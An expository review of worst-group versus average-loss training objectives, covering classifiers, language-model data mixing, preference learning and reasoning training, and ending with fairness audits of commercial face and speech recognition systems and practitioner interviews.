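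They also found that, among models trained with a robust objective, the one with the lowest tail average often had much lower worst-group accuracy than the one with the highest overall accuracy. Overall and worst-group accuracy usually rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87. A developer who cares about worst-group accuracy should measure it directly, but if that is impossible, overall accuracy is a better substitute than the tail average.

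On current evidence, the worst-group objective is most likely to help when a classifier makes errors because it relies on a known shortcut, and balancing the data does not fix the problem, as on MultiNLI. For medical images and tabular data, a developer has good reason to start with well-tuned average-loss training and choose the final model by its worst-group results.

Papers on newer methods report larger gains. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* reports that an optimiser called ALSO outperforms ordinary training and earlier robust methods on tasks that include unbalanced data, tabular data and deliberately altered inputs. ALSO's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and several of the tasks have little to do with groups of people.

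*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) changes the model as well as the objective. Its networks outline tumours and organs in medical images and send each image through different components depending on the patient's group. One version also uses the patient's clinical records. Another does not, and gives extra weight to the patients with the highest losses *within* each group, because a good group average can hide them. Compared with the strongest earlier methods, the networks reduced the gap between groups by up to 30.7%. They also raised the score at the 25th percentile of patients within a group by up to 11.5 points out of 100.

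Letting the network treat each group differently brings it closer to Singh and colleagues' conditions, under which the choice of objective matters less, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the robust loss. Some groups are also very small. In one of the radiotherapy tests, the group with the earliest-stage tumours has only 11 patients.

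## Experiments with language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers usually train one in stages, and each stage optimises an average. *Pretraining* minimises the mean cross-entropy of these predictions over a large collection of text. Many developers then train the model on annotators' choices between pairs of responses, minimising the mean loss over all the choices. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training maximises the mean reward over the problems. A model with a good average could still do poorly on some sources of text in the first stage, for people with minority preferences in the second, and on difficult kinds of problem in the third.

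### Choosing the mixture of text

Group weights have little lasting effect on a small classifier that fits every training example almost perfectly. Language models seldom fit their pretraining text that closely, because most text has many plausible continuations and there is too much of it to memorise. In the main experiment in *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a model with 8 billion parameters still had a mean loss of 1.64 on held-out text after training on about 105 billion tokens, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 19%. The model can still improve on every source of text, so the amount of training on each one matters.

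Developers can change a source's weight in the average just by changing its share of the text. DoReMi chooses the mixture in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second small model, the *proxy*, with group DRO. Each source's weight rises with the proxy's excess loss on it, measured against the reference model.
3. Average the weights over the whole of step 2, draw text in those proportions and train the large model to minimise its ordinary average loss.

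Excess loss directs the proxy towards text that a model of the same size has learned. Xie and colleagues also tried favouring the sources with the highest proxy loss or the lowest reference loss, but neither worked as well.

"DoReMi" tested its method on The Pile, a public dataset with 22 sources, using two small models of 280 million parameters to choose the data mixture for a large one. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. With this mixture, the large model's mean accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as the full large run, so reaching that accuracy took about 46% as much in total.

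The large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, including those that now supplied less text. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and can learn little from very unpredictable text, so it needs less of both. Training on more text of intermediate difficulty may then help it predict the other text too.

The gain was smaller on a second dataset, which had only eight sources. One round of DoReMi did about as well as equal proportions. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, did as well as proportions that other developers had tuned on the test tasks.

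The worst-group objective was better for choosing data than for training the final model. The table compares models of the same size on The Pile by their loss on held-out text.

| Model | Mean loss, 280 million parameters | Worst source | Mean loss, 1 billion parameters | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, default mixture | 2.32 | 2.39 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| Worst-group proxy | 2.27 | 2.33 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
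| Average loss, DoReMi mixture | 2.13 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 1.92 |

Average-loss training on the new mixture gave the lowest loss at both sizes, even on the worst source. The larger proxy did worse than the default model on every source. These runs saved no computation, since choosing the mixture took two extra runs at full size.

One likely reason for the proxy's poor results is that it trains on equal amounts of text from all 22 sources and then multiplies the losses by the weights. Web text makes up about 4.5% of each batch but gets 61% of the weight, so a small part of the batch determines most of the gradient. If gradients are equally noisy for every source, a batch with the final weights is only as informative as an evenly weighted batch about an eighth of its size. Drawing 61% of the text from the web avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues also suspect that weighting the loss instead of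 resampling the text caused the poor results.

Variance reduction might help here, despite its poor record in deep learning. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* cites good results in language modelling from MARS, an optimiser that applies a similar correction.

### Later work on data mixtures

DoReMi's advantage has not been consistent. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models of 160 million parameters on six collections of text and compared several mixing methods with equal proportions. They measured average *perplexity* ($e$ raised to the mean loss). DoReMi was better than equal proportions by 0.2 to 0.4 points on three collections, and worse by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points on the other three. The two biggest increases were large relative to the perplexities of 36 and 42 that equal proportions had given in those cases.

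DoReMi also needed two extra training runs, each as long as the final one. When Chen and colleagues limited these extra runs to half the length of the final run in total, DoReMi again beat equal proportions on three of the six collections. Their comparison did not measure worst-case excess loss, which DoReMi is designed to keep low, but Xie and colleagues had reported that DoReMi also lowered average loss.

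Chen and colleagues trace the failures to an assumption about how sources affect one another. Over a short stretch of training, the loss on source $i$ changes roughly as

$$L_i^{\text{new}}=L_i-\sum_jA_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of text from source $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is how much that text helps with source $i$. DoReMi's rule for updating the weights is equivalent to setting $A_{ij}=0$ whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. It therefore ignores any benefit that, say, books might have for predicting encyclopedia articles.

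Aioli estimates how training on each source affects the losses by briefly switching between mixtures during the main run and recording how the losses change. It then gives more weight to sources that reduce the total loss across sources. Aioli beat equal proportions on all six collections, by 0.27 points on average. It needs no extra training run, although measuring the losses repeatedly takes some computation. On these collections, minimising a plain average with better estimates of which text helps was more reliable than looking for the worst source.

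*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoReMi (perplexity 3.30) did better than equal proportions (4.13) on SlimPajama, a dataset with seven sources. The paper's own method, DoGraph, reached 3.09, and a simple rule that adjusts the weights according to current losses reached 3.10. Chen and colleagues had earlier found DoReMi slightly worse than equal proportions on a sample of the same dataset, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of training.

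Other methods don't optimise for the worst group. RegMix, as *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) extends this approach to clusters of similar text and chooses the mixture by its results on validation questions from three benchmarks. RegMix did worse than equal proportions in the SlimPajama comparison, at 4.51, even though it searches for a mixture with good average performance.

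### Whose preferences the model learns

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers fit a *reward model* $r$ that predicts the probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 as

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

and then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward.

Suppose four-fifths of annotators choose the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and the other fifth choose it 10% of the time. Overall, 74% of choices favour the longer answer, so the reward model with the lowest average loss gives it a reward $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$ higher than the shorter answer's. A reward model fitted to the minority alone would give it a reward 2.20 lower. A language model trained on the first reward model learns to write longer answers for everyone, including the minority who usually choose shorter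 ones.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits several reward models instead of one. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. During reinforcement learning, each update is then meant to raise the reward of the group of annotators whose reward is currently lowest.

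The first test used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. For each of three pairs of groups with different preferences, the sorting procedure placed every annotator in the right group after four rounds. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's for the worse-served group in each pair.

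| Pair of groups | Max-min | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| Third | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The first two columns of figures give the fairest comparison, because the max-min method also learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. Balancing the annotators, with one reward model and a plain average, closed about 70% of the gap between the 10:1 results and the max-min results. The remaining gap averages three percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, so if GPT-4 judged each prompt once, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

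The max-min method takes more computation because it refits two reward models in every round of sorting and evaluates both groups' rewards during reinforcement learning. It also has to compare reward levels between groups, although the annotators' choices reveal only differences in reward between responses. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would not change its predictions of those choices, but it could change which group appears worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point.

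*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids separate reward models. It builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which directly trains the language model to make preferred responses more likely, relative to its starting point, than rejected ones. The method minimises the highest DPO loss of any group by updating the group weights and the model together, which adds little computation. Unlike reward levels, losses on choices between responses can be compared across groups, but a group can have a high loss simply because its members disagree with one another.

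In simulations with two groups, weighting each group by the inverse of its size did nearly as well as the worst-group objective when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, this weighting had no effect, while the worst-group objective still lowered the worse group's loss.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Compared with minimising the average loss, the worst-group version gave the worst-served country a lower loss and more accurate predictions. It gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows the order of the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, against an average of 508 per country. If so, giving every country equal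 total weight would have reduced the influence of the two countries that needed more.

The prompts in this experiment name the country, so the model can give different answers for each one. Under the conditions of Singh and colleagues' theorem, training on average loss would therefore achieve the lowest possible training loss for every country. The worst-group objective presumably helped because the model learned only so much in a short training run, or because the two objectives lead to different results on new questions. Ramesh and colleagues say that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

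Neither method settles which groups to protect. The max-min method infers the groups, but it needs to be given their number in advance, along with several choices from each annotator that can be traced to that annotator. GPT-4 is probably also easier to classify when it follows a written description of a preference than a real person is. Country labels are easier to obtain, but the survey experiment treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one. If 55% of Nigerians chose an answer, the other 45% had no influence on the preference the model learned for Nigeria.

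### Hard problems in reasoning training

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training models to reason. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt out of four is right, it gets a score of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

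Panaganti, Liang and colleagues proposed two changes to GRPO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026). Both sort problems into ten groups by how often the model has recently found a right answer within eight attempts. Problems move between groups as the model improves, so nobody has to label their difficulty.

The first change gives more weight to groups with a high recent loss. For fixed groups, this approximates minimising a tilted loss. The second change keeps the average over problems as the objective but varies the number of attempts per problem, with a mean of four. The gradient estimate is most precise when the number of attempts at each problem is proportional to the square root of the variance between those attempts. If half the problems have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 9, the best split is two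 attempts at each of the first kind and six at each of the second. The average variance of the estimates is then 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four attempts at every problem.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each run's best checkpoint solved in at least one of eight attempts.

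| Model size | Ordinary GRPO | More weight on high-loss groups | Attempts varied by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points. Varying the number of attempts worked about as well as changing the weights, so most of the benefit was possible while keeping the average as the objective. Panaganti and colleagues tested the two changes only separately.

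Both methods use the same average number of attempts as ordinary GRPO, but they need more bookkeeping. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that computes the scores took 0.36 seconds per step with the new weights and 0.45 seconds with varied attempts, compared with 0.04 seconds for GRPO. Over 1,000 steps, that adds about five and seven minutes respectively. Panaganti and colleagues say this is one reason the overall run is slower.

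The main results are averages over test problems, so they show that worst-group weights can improve the average. In a small additional experiment on a mathematics benchmark, the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a standard version of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weights.

Early in training, most of the extra weight went to problems that the model already solved more often than the typical problem in the data, rather than to the hardest ones. This may have to do with the loss that sets the weights. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that the GRPO loss can be zero both when every attempt succeeds and when every attempt fails. A group of problems that the model cannot solve at all may therefore appear to need no extra weight.

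The method treats each type of task as a group and uses the actual rewards to set the weights. A strict worst-task objective still worked badly, because nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst and the other tasks got little training. The method therefore also considers how fast each task is improving.

How much the model learns from each task depends on both the task's weight and the share of its problems that are useful, meaning that attempts at them earn differing rewards. Suppose 80% of the problems in one task produce identical rewards on every attempt, compared with 20% in another. If training samples both tasks equally, the first supplies only a fifth of the useful problems. Ramesh and colleagues correct this by generating extra attempts for tasks like the first until the useful problems match the intended proportions.

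In one experiment, a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters was trained with a worst-task objective on arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles, each at three levels of difficulty, making nine tasks in total. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO. DAPO therefore improved on GRPO by about 10 points without a worst-task objective. It samples all tasks equally, but replaces problems whose sampled answers all receive the same reward, and it changes the limits on each update. The setting with the best worst-task accuracy had lower average accuracy than settings that put less emphasis on the worst task.

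Despite its extra sampling, the new method was faster than DAPO in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model with mathematics, science and pattern problems. It reached 25% accuracy on the worst task in about 5.5 hours, while DAPO took about 13.3 hours.

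## Observation of deployed systems and of their developers

In an experiment, researchers can change the objective and keep everything else the same. Outside testers of a commercial system usually do not know its objective or training data, but they can compare its errors across groups. Since 2018, several such audits have found systems that performed well on average but poorly for particular groups.

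### Face analysis software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that labels a face as male or female. Overall accuracy was 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Megvii and 93.7% for Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. For women with darker skin, accuracy was 65.3% for IBM, 65.5% for Megvii and below 80% for Microsoft. For men with lighter skin, no system's error rate was above 0.8%.

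Existing test sets could easily hide a high error rate on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two benchmark collections of faces had lighter skin. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, an error rate of 34.7% on them adds only 1.7 percentage points to the overall error.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women, against 8.7% and 6.6% overall. The difference suggests that publicity prompted the repairs, although the companies in the first audit were not a random sample.

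On the six points, raising the slope to help group A raised the average loss. Here the worst group's errors and the overall errors fell together, so the old models could have been improved for one group without making another worse off. Microsoft credited broader training data and an improved classifier, but this doesn't establish whether it also changed its objective. The effects of changing the data and changing the objective are hard to separate, because adding photographs of darker-skinned women gives them more weight in the average, as a change of objective would, but also gives the model new information about them.

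### Speech recognition

The usual measure of a transcription system is its *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found an average rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If one speaker in eight is Black, the overall rate is 21%, close to the rate for white speakers alone. The gap between the two groups persisted when both said identical phrases. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts that Koenecke and colleagues therefore traced it to the acoustic models, which process the sound, rather than to differences in what people said.

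Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, had 16 people from the north-western United States read word lists, four from each of four ethnic groups. They tested the systems as they stood in 2022. The table shows word error rates in per cent. (The Yakama are a Native American people.)

| System | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
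|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Apple | 24 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Google | 26 | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| IBM | 21 | 21 | 35 | 23 |

IBM's error rate was the same for African American and white speakers, although Scott and colleagues call the gaps consistent across systems. Amazon's error rate for its worst group was lower than any other system's rate for its best group. A ChicanX customer of Apple would therefore have gained more by switching to Amazon than if Apple's system had worked as well for every group as it did for white speakers. However, each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice can change a result considerably.

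Newer systems make fewer errors but still have gaps between groups. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes an audit of two commercial models that listen and reply in speech, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2. Each model was given the same texts in different voices, so harder questions can't explain the gaps. OpenAI's model answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. The other model scored 94.6% and 89.8%. For both models, the worst group's error rate was 1.9 times the best group's, about the same ratio as in the 2020 audit, although the tasks and groups were different.

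An average can also hide high error rates on some types of recording. In a dictation test, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that Zoom's system had a word error rate of 7.4% on quiet English and GPT-Live's had 7.3%. On whispered English, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference came from words that Zoom's system left out. The size of the whispered-English difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 52 percentage points.

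Testing one component of a system may not be enough to detect bias. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) found no significant difference in transcription errors between monolingual and multilingual speakers in the UK. The bias named in its title is in the screening results, and checking only the transcripts would have missed it.

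### A police face search

British police use software to compare a suspect's photograph with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software that used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

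The software ranked the right photograph first in 99.9% of searches for people who were in the collection. For people who were absent, the results depended on the *threshold*, the minimum similarity score at which the software lists a photograph as a possible match. The table gives percentages of searches.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, white men | False match, Black women |
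|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 8.4 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women. Both figures understate the rate for Black women, which was 9.9%, because they also include Black men (0.4%) or white women (0.1%). Only 60 Black women took part, so their rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

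A threshold of 0.90 removes false matches for everyone, but the software then finds 97.9% of the Asian people in the collection, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. Which group is worst off, and by how much, depends on whether false matches or missed matches matter more.

The test photographs were mostly clearer than a typical security camera image, and the laboratory didn't test the officers who check each match. The laboratory found that the choice of people to search for can matter more than the software's bias. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. When the testers reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, that share fell to 9%.

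Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, though this figure doesn't separate correct matches from false ones. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Raising the threshold had required no retraining, so the amount of computation was not a reason for the reversal.

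The government has since chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that it has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. At those settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, it found 100% of people in every group and made no false matches. Cognitec, which made the old software, told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias. The police database was still running version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. These tests compare finished products, so they don't show whether the newer ones have better training data, a different objective or a better network.

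### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

Suppose a system has an error rate of 30% for one group and 20% for another. At least four causes could produce the gap, and each calls for a different test:

- *The objective.* If the developer retrains with more weight on the first group and its errors fall, the original weights were part of the cause.
- *Missing data.* If adding examples from the first group helps more than weighting the existing ones, the model lacked information.
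- *Wrong labels.* Experts can check a sample of the recorded answers for each group.
- *Harder cases.* If a model trained only for the first group, with plenty of accurate data, still has an error rate of 30%, another objective won't help.

Only the developer can run most of these tests. Wrong labels are especially hard to detect, because an auditor who scores the system against the same labels may find no gap even if one exists.

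Errors within one face recognition system can have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US standards institute, separates missed matches from false ones. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. For example, a camera may under-expose dark skin or point at the wrong angle for someone very tall, and reweighting the training loss can't restore detail that the camera failed to record. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, which can happen when the training data include too few people from a group.

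Audits also don't reliably show how common such gaps are, because researchers tend to test systems where they expect to find one. NIST's programme is more systematic because it tests the algorithms that companies submit. In 2019 NIST found differences between groups in most of these algorithms. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences remain.

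### Missing group labels

Developers can't minimise the loss of the worst-off group, or even measure it, without knowing who belongs to each group. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) calls this data too sparse for general fairness measurement. People who answer may also differ from those who don't. LinkedIn considered correcting for this statistically but rejected the method, partly because it would need recalibrating for every system.

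The law can encourage developers to look for gaps between groups while restricting their use of group labels. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers involved in US lending. Every interviewee from a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team, and inspections by regulators were the main reason for its work. But lenders usually have no record of applicants' race, so they have to estimate it. They also check that no input to a model reveals a protected characteristic too closely. A worst-group objective needs group labels only during training, but interviewees saw legal risks in using these labels to correct a model.

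Airbnb also relies on estimated group membership, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes. Estimates can make a gap look smaller. Suppose the method puts a fifth of each of two equally large groups into the other, and its mistakes are unrelated to the system's errors. True error rates of 35% and 19% then appear as

$$0.8\times35+0.2\times19=31.8\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\times19+0.2\times35=22.2\%.$$

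The measured gap is 9.6 points instead of 16. Training on these labels would also give some of the extra weight to the wrong people.

Some methods, such as the tail average, need no group labels, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys others for use with incomplete demographic records. But a developer who uses one of these methods still needs group labels for some test data to find out whether it helped a particular group.

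### Deadlines, targets and tools

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems. Awareness of fairness and other harms has grown, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often don't fit their product or way of working.

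Fairness also competes with other targets. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. The practitioners' projects often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness, and 12 of the 26 reported limited or no evaluation of it. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues, which included a survey of 267 practitioners and found that researchers concentrated on correcting algorithms while practitioners prioritised collecting data and checking systems with limited demographic information.

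For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers in 2022 who built recommender systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The engineers spent over half their time building and validating models. The company's fairness team usually joined only after a model had gone into online testing, and most engineers could decide whether to act on its advice. They normally followed advice to remove one feature, but larger changes required a wider discussion. The engineers treated service failures as emergencies and unfairness as less urgent.

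Ready-made software also makes average loss the easier objective to use. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, averages the losses in each batch unless the developer chooses otherwise. A worst-group objective needs only a little more code, but someone has to define the groups, supply the labels and maintain the code. The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed typically wrote more than five new fairness metrics per project, and half had trouble reusing earlier metrics because co-workers had not documented them.

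### Benchmarks and company reports

Developers have a reason to optimise the mean score if their models will be ranked by it. The dictation test shows that such a ranking may reveal little. Ten of its thirteen entries had error rates between 3.9% and 9.5% on quiet English, and their order there was a poor guide to how they performed in the other conditions.

Benchmarks can weight groups differently. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) averages the error rates of 50 languages, so each language counts equally however many speakers it has. It also caps the errors on each clip so that a model stuck repeating itself can't dominate the score. The score is still an average, so it would be 15% if 45 languages had an error rate of 10% and five had 60%. NIST, by contrast, publishes the best and worst groups' rates for each algorithm, along with the ratio of the worst to the mean.

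Reports from AI companies may give both an average and a breakdown. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave a mean score of 86.4% on an exam covering 57 subjects. It also listed scores for the exam in English and in translation, ranging from 85.5% in English to 62.0% in Telugu. Readers could find the worst language, but the mean was the headline figure.

Companies do not always report known gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved disclosed. It classes the 2020 speech recognition results as "missed" because it found no disclosure of the problem by the five companies before or after the audit.

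### Computing cost compared with the other reasons

Yan and colleagues list nine obstacles to fairness work, and the amount of computation required is not among them. The closest is the number of user groups. One engineer spoke of "thousands of groups", but another who raised the same problem added that most of the training data were too sparse. The reduction to weighted averages handles many groups well, but it does not supply missing examples.

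The remedies that take the least computation don't require a new objective. Choosing the final model by its worst-group results worked well in the experiments with classifiers, and it needs no extra training runs if the developer is already comparing several models. Where labels exist, updating the group weights during training also adds little to the running time. If computation were the main obstacle, we would expect developers with labels to use these methods routinely.

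The interviews can't settle the question, because a team without labels or time may never learn how much computing another objective would need. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments, so most report the obstacles practitioners describe, not what happens when someone removes one. The studies also cover much of the world poorly, since 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia. For large language models, where a single training run can be very expensive, computing cost may well matter more than it did to these engineers.
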